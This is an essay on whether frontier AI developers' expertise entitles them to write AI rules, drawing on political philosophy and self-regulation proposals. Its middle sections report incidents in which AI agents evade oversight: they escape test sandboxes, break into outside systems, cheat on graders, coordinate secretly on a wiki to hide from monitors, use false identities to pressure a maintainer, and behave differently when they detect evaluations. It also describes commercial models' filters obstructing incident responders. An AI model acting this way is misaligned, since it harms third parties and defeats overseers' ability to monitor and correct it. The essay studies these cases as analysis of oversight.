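# Technical Expertise as a Basis for AI Developers' Authority to Make Rules

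## What do AI developers claim when they appeal to their expertise?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In 2026 the term covers OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini); most lists add Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and a few Chinese companies. These companies also write many of the rules for their systems. They decide which dangers to test for before a release, what a model will refuse to do and what customers may use it for. One defence of this arrangement is that the companies should write the rules because their technical expertise gives them the best understanding of the risks.

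The defence has a long history outside AI. Philosophers since Plato have argued over whether knowing best gives anyone a right to rule, and professions from medicine to stockbroking have asked to police themselves, arguing in part that outsiders could not judge their work. The question matters in practice for AI because public rules are limited. By late 2026 the US Congress had passed no safety requirements for frontier AI. California's SB 53, the best-known state law, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan that they write themselves.

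### Which rules developers write

SB 53 requires a safety framework, in which a developer publishes its own rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI (2026) treats its version, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond current law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, wrote that the framework requires the company to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, a judgment OpenAI makes itself.

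Developers also publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above instructions from businesses that build products on the model, and ranks those above instructions from ordinary users. Usage terms are contracts that set what customers, including governments, may do with a model. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Department of War responded by designating the company a supply chain risk.

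Finally, several developers may agree on shared industry standards. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that the three companies planned their own standards body, without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, its standards would cover the tests a model must undergo before release, safety incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. Nobody had yet said what the body could do to a company that broke its standards.

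Developers can justify some of these rules without appealing to expertise. Customers agree to usage terms, for example, and any seller may attach conditions to a product. A safety framework is harder to defend this way because it sets how much danger the company will tolerate, and that danger may fall on people who have never used the product, such as the owner of a website that an escaped AI agent breaks into. Expertise matters as a justification mainly for rules like this, where the developer cannot point to the consent of the people who bear the consequences.

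### Advice, orders and results

Political scientists call rules that non-state bodies make, monitor or enforce private regulation. Self-regulation is the special case in which the regulated firms, or their association, make the rules. It varies widely in strength. An essay favouring AI self-regulation in City Journal, an American policy magazine, describes a range from codes of professional ethics, through technical standards, to private organisations that enforce rules with powers granted by Congress. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is near the weak end of this range. Under it, the companies will set their own minimum internal standards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

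The usual example at the strong end is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that such a body can investigate, fine, and expel its members, and that expulsion puts most brokers out of the business. Cato also describes a drift in which the private organisation keeps much of the technical expertise and daily work while the federal government increasingly determines the rules and reviews the decisions. A proposal for "a FINRA for AI" can therefore mean rule by the industry or something fairly close to rule by a public agency.

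All these proposals involve two senses of authority. Someone has epistemic authority on a subject when others have reason to believe their judgement about it. Someone has practical authority over others when those people have a duty to do as they are told. A doctor who advises a patient to stop smoking has epistemic authority. The patient is probably foolish to ignore her, but he breaks no duty to her by doing so. A court that orders the same man to pay his neighbour damages has practical authority. He must pay even if he believes, perhaps correctly, that the judge misread the law, because her authority does not depend on knowing the law better than everyone else in court.

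Expert private bodies seldom have an elected mandate, so they usually ask people to accept their authority because of their results. Political scientists call this output legitimacy, meaning that people accept a rule-maker because its rules solve problems well, regardless of who chose it. Input legitimacy, by contrast, comes from giving the people who live under the rules a say in them. For example, voters didn't choose the engineers who standardised the shipping container, but hardly anyone objects, because the containers stack and ports everywhere can lift them.

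The defence from output legitimacy also requires that outsiders be able to judge the results, as ports and shippers could with the container standard. If AI is so hard to understand that outsiders cannot write good rules for it, they will also struggle to tell whether the developers' rules are good, at least until something goes visibly wrong. A developer who relies on this defence therefore cannot claim knowledge so superior that other people would be unable to check the results.

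### The argument in steps

Stated in full, the appeal to expertise runs as follows.

1. Building an AI system gives its builders better knowledge of its risks than other people have.
2. Good rules for the system depend on that knowledge.
3. Nobody else has the knowledge, or could get it in time.
4. So the builders should make the rules.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and chairman, has given an example of why making rules might require technical knowledge. According to Al-Sibai's *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*, he told a US House committee in May 2023 that a European Union law required AI systems in critical uses to be able to explain themselves. He said current systems cannot do that, so by his account the law demanded the impossible. The example is weaker than he thought, because legislators might know that current systems fail this test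 and want to keep them out of critical uses for that reason.

The third premise contains two claims. The first is that people outside the industry cannot understand the technology. The second is that they could learn, but the technology would have changed by the time they had. The legal scholar Gavoor (2026) relies on the second in *Governing AI Without Agencies*. He argues that statutes move slowly and their technical definitions expire, so the text of a regulation becomes outdated faster than the technology it regulates.

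The distinction matters because a government can fix a lack of ability by hiring. In its blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asked Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, special hiring powers, competitive pay and access to classified computing. It added that no private company can replicate some of the federal government's resources, including classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If so, nobody holds all the relevant knowledge, and developers need the government's knowledge to deal with some of the gravest risks. The argument from speed is less affected, since a well-staffed office can still fall a model generation behind.

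Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on the builders using their knowledge in other people's interest, a premise that its defenders rarely state. A garage mechanic knows better than the car's owner whether the brakes need replacing, but he also earns money by replacing them. Al-Sibai made the same point about Schmidt's position, saying that the companies have a clear conflict of interest.

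Schmidt has voiced the doubt himself. MIT Sloan quotes him asking how anyone would get chief executives who are "driven by revenue", whatever they say, to agree on anything. OpenAI's account of its own conduct also suggests that a well-meaning developer can lose ground to rivals by being cautious. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety work. Two months later, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports, it cited the competitive disadvantage of the pause as a reason for common standards.

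One can defend the missing premise without assuming goodwill. The Live Science opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes the AI companies as hostages of one another, since a disaster at one would damage them all, and concludes that self-preservation is enough motive for rivals to agree on strict rules. That is plausible for spectacular accidents, but much less so for harms that are slow, hard to trace to a company, or suffered by people whose anger has little effect on the industry.

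Even if every developer were selfless, the argument would have another gap. It infers practical authority, the right to make rules that others must follow, from epistemic authority, the expertise that gives others reason to trust one's judgment. The philosopher David Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who appeal to developers' expertise draw different conclusions from it. Some want developers to set the limits by themselves. Others want the state to set the goals and developers to choose how to meet them. Still others ask only that developers be heard. Evidence that developers know a great deal is nearly enough to justify the last position, but it supports the first two much less.

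Schmidt gave the best-known statement of the claim that developers alone should set the limits, on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. He said he would much rather have the current companies "define reasonable boundaries". He argued that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible and that no one in government could get it right. Hetzner, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, reports that Schmidt feared premature government rules would be too restrictive and wanted "the key players" to agree on how to avoid a race to the bottom. He was therefore asking for collective rules, not suggesting that each company could do as it liked.

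Schmidt was a former executive by then, and the people running the leading companies took different positions that month. *How three tech insiders view AI regulation* (Moon, 2023) compares their positions. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international agency, like the one for atomic energy, with authority to audit AI companies. Sundar Pichai of Google wanted governments to develop policy frameworks. Schmidt later moved toward their view. In December 2024, according to *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024), he said that government had a role and that technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions", which still leaves technologists among those who decide.

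The case for industry rule came back in 2026 in a more careful form. The City Journal essay concedes that AI needs regulation, but says that no one in government can or should try to work out what kind, so the companies must frame it. The essay draws on Gavoor, who proposes government-backed self-regulatory organisations. Federal agencies would reinforce the industry's standards by tying government purchasing to benchmarks, and Congress could later write the standards into law and override conflicting state rules. Gavoor argues that companies would find this economically rational, and the essay quotes him as saying that they govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". City Journal also compares the plan to a get-out-of-jail-free card. These remarks are candid, but they weaken the missing premise, because a firm that regulates itself to keep the government away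 has reason to stop once the government loses interest.

Lawfare, a site on law and national security, published a different argument for the same kind of institution. The argument is that AI companies face a collective action problem, in which each gains by cutting corners that all would prefer nobody cut, so the industry needs a body that can bind every company under federal supervision. This hardly depends on developers having special knowledge.

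In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA-style standards body for AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that companies would at first submit their models to it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) lists Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft among the executives who backed the proposal. Hassabis argued that industry would have to provide most of the funding, because the body would need first-rate technical people and a great deal of computing power. On this argument, a regulator with enough money could buy the knowledge it needs, and the developers' advantage is that they have the money.

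The three companies originally wanted federal oversight for such a body. Stan's report says they decided to go ahead alone after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the dominant American developers of forming a cartel in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that nobody disputes the need for guardrails and that "the dispute is over who writes them". As a competitor, Gomez has his own interest in who writes the rules. His complaint is still a problem for the argument from expertise, because Cohere also builds large models and so has some of the knowledge that is supposed to qualify the rule-makers.

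In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits on the power of their models until researchers can better monitor what the models do. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and that Pachocki did not say where to set the first one. OpenAI adopted the proposal a week later and called on other developers to make the same commitment. This is very close to the agreement among key players that Schmidt asked for in 2023, though OpenAI also wants binding law.

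Developers have described this wish for law in some detail, and it mostly takes the middle form, in which the state sets the ends and developers choose the means. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. It proposed that the most capable models be required to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and if it missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would publish the findings and say how they had responded. In September, in the essay that described the Preparedness Framework, Lehane conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for frontier risks and called for mandatory national requirements, complemented by industry standards.

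Anthropic would give the government more power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that government should have the legal power to block dangerous releases. The Decoder reports that he also wants qualified third parties to conduct mandatory testing, similar to aircraft inspection, for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the others. A draft bill that Anthropic later offered Congress would limit the government's power to narrow circumstances. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the government could stop a model only for an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological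 weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developers' control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington.

Anthropic's bill somewhat blurs the division between ends and means, because a developer drafted its threshold of 50 people, which is clearly an end. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* complains more generally that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they have designed it. The column cites Altman, who told Politico that he favours a "lighter touch" and that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits. Congress could change the number 50, and a company that publishes a draft gives legislators a specific proposal to dispute. But when legislators work from the company's text, the division of labour is less strict than the blueprint suggests.

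Regulation can keep the split between ends and means while giving developers a smaller role. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that government set the objectives and license private regulators to work out the technical methods. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators instead of regulating themselves. Hadfield and Clark accept that officials may lack the skill to write detailed technical rules, but deny that only developers have it. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the idea has at least one supporter inside a frontier developer.

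The most modest claim is that rule-makers should consult developers, and few people oppose it. Hassabis, who was chair of Google DeepMind by December 2026, came close to making this claim when he backed a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes him as saying that such questions "cannot be left to technologists alone". Critics of the industry can agree with that, but they tend to worry about what happens after the consultation, when the developers who shared their knowledge also draft the rules.

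### Who authorised the developers?

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the political scientists Erman and Furendal ask what kind of authority technology companies have, and whether that kind entitles its holder to decide for others. They identify three kinds among private actors in AI governance. Epistemic authority comes from a position as a trustworthy judge of what counts as knowledge; OpenAI and DeepMind have it because their research papers inform regulators. Market authority is influence over economic and political decisions that comes from a company's commercial position. Their example is Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI and owns the coding platform GitHub. Moral authority belongs to organisations whose mission is to promote goals that people generally regard as good, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross.

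The classification helps explain why the developers' position is hard to assess. The same firms hold both epistemic and market authority, and an official who gives way to one of them may not know which kind of authority he is responding to. Market authority also differs from the practical authority of the judge's order, because it makes people comply, or makes it expensive not to, without giving them a duty to.

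Erman and Furendal then separate two democratic roles. "Democratic agents" decide on policies and laws on behalf of others, and they must be authorised to do so by those entitled to grant that power. Citizens may authorise them directly, as when they elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, as when the governments they elected appoint the European Commission. "Agents of democracy" only strengthen democratic values such as transparency and accountability. A company that publishes its safety framework might be an agent of democracy, if it means what it publishes, but this does not entitle it to decide for anyone, because nobody has authorised it. Good results would not entitle it either. In Erman and Furendal's view, judging governance by outcomes alone treats it as carrying out an agenda already set and overlooks who set it.

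A developer can fairly reply that it is not deciding on anyone's behalf. It is setting conditions for its own product, and it needs no public mandate for that, just as a restaurant needs none to write its menu. This reply works for most usage terms and for much of what a model will or won't say. It works badly for a safety framework, because people can't avoid the harm from a mistaken judgement about biological weapons by declining to use the product. It works even worse for an industry-wide limit on how capable AI may become, because that decision affects everyone's future, whoever makes it.

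Erman and Furendal do not rule out private rule-makers. States gave the Red Cross a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor compliance with the laws of war, and bodies with moral authority, and possibly those with epistemic authority, might one day receive a similar mandate for AI. Erman and Furendal think the prospects are bleak for companies whose influence comes from the market. By this test, the change of plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI was a large one. The three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, which could have claimed an indirect mandate from American voters. The body they now plan to launch by themselves would have its members' knowledge and money but no authorisation from anyone else.

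## What do developers know about their systems' risks that outsiders do not?

Steps 1 and 3 of the argument from expertise are that builders know a system's risks best, and that nobody else has that knowledge or could get it in time. Both steps treat knowledge of several subjects as a single thing: how the developer trained the system, what the system can do, how it behaves inside the company, how it fails in particular settings, and how its harms affect people outside. Developers know far more than anyone else about training, but their advantage shrinks on subjects further from the company and closer to the people affected.

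### Training

A developer chooses the training data and decides which behaviour to reward. It holds the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds, and it keeps records of each training run. Outsiders usually get a finished product, and some models never leave the company.

OpenAI's investigation of an attack by its own agents shows how much this access can matter. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The model most responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents had cheated in increasingly complex ways during a training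 run that contributed to this model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. Some agents had also begun passing one another messages without permission, which OpenAI believes they learned from training that taught models to work in teams.

The records also helped explain why the agents were so persistent. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack were among those 198. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating. Many carried on because they reasoned that the automatic grader would check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version did not. No outsider could have worked this out without OpenAI's records and code, and anyone writing rules for such tests would want to know it.

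Money and staff add to the developers' advantage. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. These figures come from an opinion article and cover the whole private sector, including firms that have never trained a large model. Hatheway's more relevant claim is that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. If so, part of the companies' advantage comes from whom they employ, and public hiring could reduce it.

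### What a model can do

Developers cannot tell what a model can do just from knowing how they trained it. A model's abilities develop during training instead of being written in one at a time like the features of ordinary software, so developers have to run tests to find them. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that safety testing comes before a model's release because "we don't yet know what it is capable of". A developer can start testing earlier and test more than anyone else. But an outsider with access to the same model can run the same kind of experiment, and a specialist in biology or computer security might design a better one.

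The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a good example of this kind of public expertise. The British government set it up in November 2023 to evaluate frontier models, and companies have given it access to some of them before release. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models. AISI's published *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI wrote that it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

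AISI also admitted mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its limits. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, so the behaviour continued for three days before AISI's general security monitoring detected it. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk, and it says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. This is some evidence for the argument from speed.

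Even developers' own tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with close to 80% accuracy and adjusted their behaviour accordingly. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently when it does not recognise a test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

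Models can also mistake real systems for part of a test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real companies' systems during earlier tests. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did, and Claude mostly treated the companies as part of the exercise. The result of a test therefore depends on what the model believes about its situation, which the tester can only partly observe. Testers can look for evidence of those beliefs in the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI found this reasoning much less revealing of potential misbehaviour in its new model, Astra. Lack of access does not explain the problem, because OpenAI has as much access to Astra as anyone could have.

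### Behaviour inside the company

Developers' greatest practical advantage over outsiders is probably knowing what their models do in internal tests, since only they and their partners can read the logs. Outsiders can't learn much about this by testing the public product. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's public setup.

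Hugging Face nevertheless noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, although OpenAI's own systems and staff had given it several warnings. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents caused an outage, and OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed its cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI, the people leading the repair did not know about the message board or the significance of the messages on it.

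The agents broke into Hugging Face a few days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intrusion by an AI agent system and did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, four days after the disclosure. OpenAI's first statement (2026), on 21 July, acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems when the two companies' teams made contact. According to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the FBI had also heard of the attack before OpenAI noticed it.

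Some people at OpenAI had seen the message board, but the people who needed to know about it worked in another part of the company. When a developer claims to know its systems best, it matters whether the people making decisions have that knowledge or whether it is only somewhere in the company's files.

On 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Within a day it had found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the records for about three months. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the test environment had realised that the machines were connected to the internet.

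OpenAI took even longer to discover the Australian breach. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a chronology by the Australian Computer Society's news service, draws on documents the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency read the email the next day. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI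 found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

These cases give defenders of the developers some support. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the government's inquiry would also ask why. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. The developers found the breaches by searching their own records, which nobody else could have done.

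But the developers found them weeks or months after the event. A company deciding whether to continue a test needs to know what its agents are doing while the test is running, and neither company knew this. According to Step 3, outsiders could not get the relevant knowledge in time, but in these cases the developers did not either.

### Particular settings and the people harmed

Hugging Face also learned from the attack how AI models' safety filters can hinder an emergency response, something AI companies were badly placed to see. To reconstruct what the agents had done, its staff first submitted the attack records to leading commercial AI models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own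 computers. The filters' developers could have predicted that they would sometimes obstruct defenders, but Hugging Face had experienced the effects during an emergency, and said it would share what it learned with the companies concerned.

People who use or maintain a system often have this sort of advantage, because they know what normally happens there. The volunteer who refused the malicious code in AISI's exercise had no special knowledge of Mythos 5, but did know the software project. Something similar happened at DseWiki, a little-used German-language wiki about programming. Nolan reports that OpenAI's agents used it as a message board for roughly two months and made more than 15,000 edits, many of them sharing tips for cheating on tests and hiding from human monitors. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers,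 later pieced together what had happened from the site itself.

OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and did not say when it had learned of the incident. If the employees are right, the company knew more than outsiders partly because it kept the incident quiet. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, complains more generally that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI" to learn what is happening.

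It is even harder to tell from a developer's logs how a harm affects people. OpenAI could tell Australia which kinds of file its agent had opened, but its engineers had no particular insight into how much Australians would mind. Officials at Services Australia rated the impact as low, while Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Both may have been right, since damage to a website is different from damage to public trust in a health service.

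People affected by a break-in may not notice it, or may notice it but be unable to trace it to its source. A full account of an incident therefore usually needs both the developer's records and the experience of the people affected.

### Who can judge a frontier model?

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise that help in comparing developers with regulators. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field and advance it. Interactional expertise is enough command of the field's language and ideas to discuss the work seriously with the people who do it, without being able to do it oneself. For example, a journalist who has covered surgery for twenty years may ask a surgeon excellent questions but is not qualified to operate.

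Rost applies the distinction to AI. Today's governance relies on interactional expertise, which lets a regulator talk credibly with developers without building systems. Rost argues that this kind of expertise starts to become inadequate as the systems become harder to judge. But AISI does not fit the description well, because its staff design and run evaluations, which gives them contributory expertise in testing even if they have never trained a frontier model. Expertise is also specific to a field, so an engineer with contributory expertise in training models may have only interactional expertise in hospital administration, or none.

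Rost argues more broadly that oversight requires an overseer who can independently judge what it oversees. A companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), calls this condition "cognitive comparability" and argues that governance theory depends on it without saying so. Where the condition holds, disclosure can restore oversight. Rost's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It predicts about as well as untrained volunteers, and only its owner's claim of trade secrecy keeps outsiders from examining it. A court or legislature could remove that barrier by ordering disclosure.

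Rost thinks disclosure fails for the most capable models for two reasons. First, a model that recognises tests may adjust its behaviour, so even an evaluator with full access to the weights and training logs cannot tell what it will do in use. Second, where companies govern themselves, the same company writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, so publishing more documents still leaves no one outside the company who can check them.

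Rost tested the argument by rating six governance arrangements on six criteria from political theory, such as legitimacy and accountability. The voluntary commitments of frontier developers failed on four criteria and showed strain on the other two. American regulation of AI medical devices showed strain on only one. The comparison is suggestive at most. Rost made all the ratings alone, and concedes that the sample cannot show whether the voluntary commitments rated poorly because the models are hard to judge or because the institutions are weak.

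Developers may come closest to understanding the systems, but the difficulty with models that recognise tests applies to them as well, so Rost's argument is a weak reason to leave the rules to them. If full access to weights and logs does not reveal what a model will do, the company with that access does not know either. It may still know more than a regulator, but that does not guarantee it knows enough to set a safe limit.

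### Weak science and withheld access

Defenders of the developers can reasonably argue that outsiders are in a worse position to judge these risks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that test results show much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI, and called the evaluation of more complex systems "a mess". A government that took over writing safety standards now would have to rely on the same evaluation methods.

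*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from AI policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, bases a moderate defence of the present arrangement on that uncertainty. Ball grants that nobody knows the best standards. He doubts that officials could design standards that improve on current practice, thinks their attempts would probably make safety worse, and expects technologists to lead in working out better ones. He therefore considers trusting the companies the best option for now. This argument is more persuasive than the claim that developers already understand the risks, because it requires only that they are learning faster than officials. Ball adds, however, that nobody can verify that the companies follow their own safety plans, and he wants auditors to do so. The incidents of 2026 support him on that point, since Anthropic's own review found failures that its routine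 checks had missed.

Outsiders also know less because developers control access to their systems, which better science would not change. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, but got four. According to the field's voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Palisade Research, another nonprofit, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Rost notes that AISI cannot compel a company to give it access, and that nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses. OpenAI also set the terms for the outside investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack.

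Companies have some good reasons for limiting access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any safeguards, and logs can contain private data. Those reasons justify secure rooms and careful vetting. But when a trusted evaluator gets four days instead of 20, the reason has more to do with release schedules. Companies have rarely given outsiders more time and access, so it is uncertain how much of the developers' advantage would survive if they did. Some of it surely would, especially their knowledge of training. But according to step 3, nobody else could get the knowledge, and a developer cannot prove that by pointing to outsiders' ignorance when it could reduce that ignorance by opening its records.

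## Does knowing more give anyone the right to make rules for others?

If the companies understood every risk of their systems better than anyone else, steps 1 to 3 of the argument from expertise would be true. Step 4, that the builders should therefore make the rules, would still need a defence, because it moves from what some people know to what other people must do.

Political philosophers call rule by those who know best epistocracy. Most of them reject it, but they disagree about why, and some of their objections would allow experts much more authority than others would.

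### The expert/boss fallacy

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out the usual argument for epistocracy in three premises: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and if there are true answers and some people know them, those people should rule. Democrats have often denied the first premise, treating political opinions as matters of taste, or the second, holding that everyone is about equally knowledgeable.

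David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, thinks democrats cannot defeat the case for rule by experts by denying that political questions have true answers or that some people judge them better than others. Anyone who believes that sex discrimination is unjust already accepts that there are such truths, and nearly everyone thinks that some people judge these matters much worse than others. Both premises are even easier to accept for AI, because whether a model can help somebody build a weapon is largely a question of fact, and few people can answer it.

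Estlund instead attacks the third premise, that knowing more gives someone the right to rule. In a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's debate site, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The premise is appealing partly because of medicine, where it would be stupid to choose a treatment by vote. But a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, and even a brilliant surgeon does something terrible by operating on an unwilling stranger. Most people never consented to the government that rules them, so someone who wants to rule them because of his expertise needs a justification other than consent.

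His example was religion. If knowing best were enough to give someone the right to rule, then whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism was true. Most people, including most Catholics, would find that alarming. The argument has the same form if economists or AI engineers replace the Catholics.

Estlund also proposes a test for when a claim to rule succeeds. Its justification must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Some don't qualify, such as that of a man who objects to equal rights because he thinks his race should govern the others. But a mistaken view can still qualify. Even if an atheist is wrong about God, Catholic doctrine doesn't give the Pope the right to coerce him.

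Estlund doubts that any group's claim to know better could pass this test. The educated are probably the best candidates, but a reasonable citizen might agree that education improves political judgement and still worry that educated people as a group share some other trait that damages it. In the past the trait might have been their race, class or religion, and in future it might be something nobody has yet noticed. Her doubt is enough to defeat the claim if it is reasonable, even if it is mistaken.

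Frontier developers' possible sources of bias are easy to see. The people who know most about frontier AI systems chose to build them, work for companies that sell them, and in many cases own shares in those companies. A reasonable person can accept that they know the technology best and still doubt that they are the best judges of what it should be allowed to do.

Estlund does care whether decisions are good. If fairness were all that mattered, he argues, a country could settle its laws by tossing a coin, which gives everyone an equal chance at no expense. People expect more of a decision procedure, and his model is the jury. Because a properly conducted trial tends to get the right answer, its verdict is binding even when it is wrong. A jailer who is sure that the jury made a mistake is still not allowed to release the prisoner. Similarly, a developer who was right that Congress had passed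 a foolish safety law would still have a duty to obey it, within limits.

### Caplan, Brennan and the charge of circularity

Caplan had argued that American voters hold systematically mistaken beliefs about economics, and that economists and college graduates should therefore have more say. In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), he argued that Estlund's challenge, "what makes you boss?", applies to majorities too. Majorities also give people orders, he wrote, and a panel of economists that blocks a tariff is only stopping the majority from bossing consumers. He reasoned that if it is arrogant to give orders because one knows better, it must be more arrogant to give them without knowing better. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* that majorities are bosses, but he held that some answers to his question are satisfactory and "because I know best" is not one of them.

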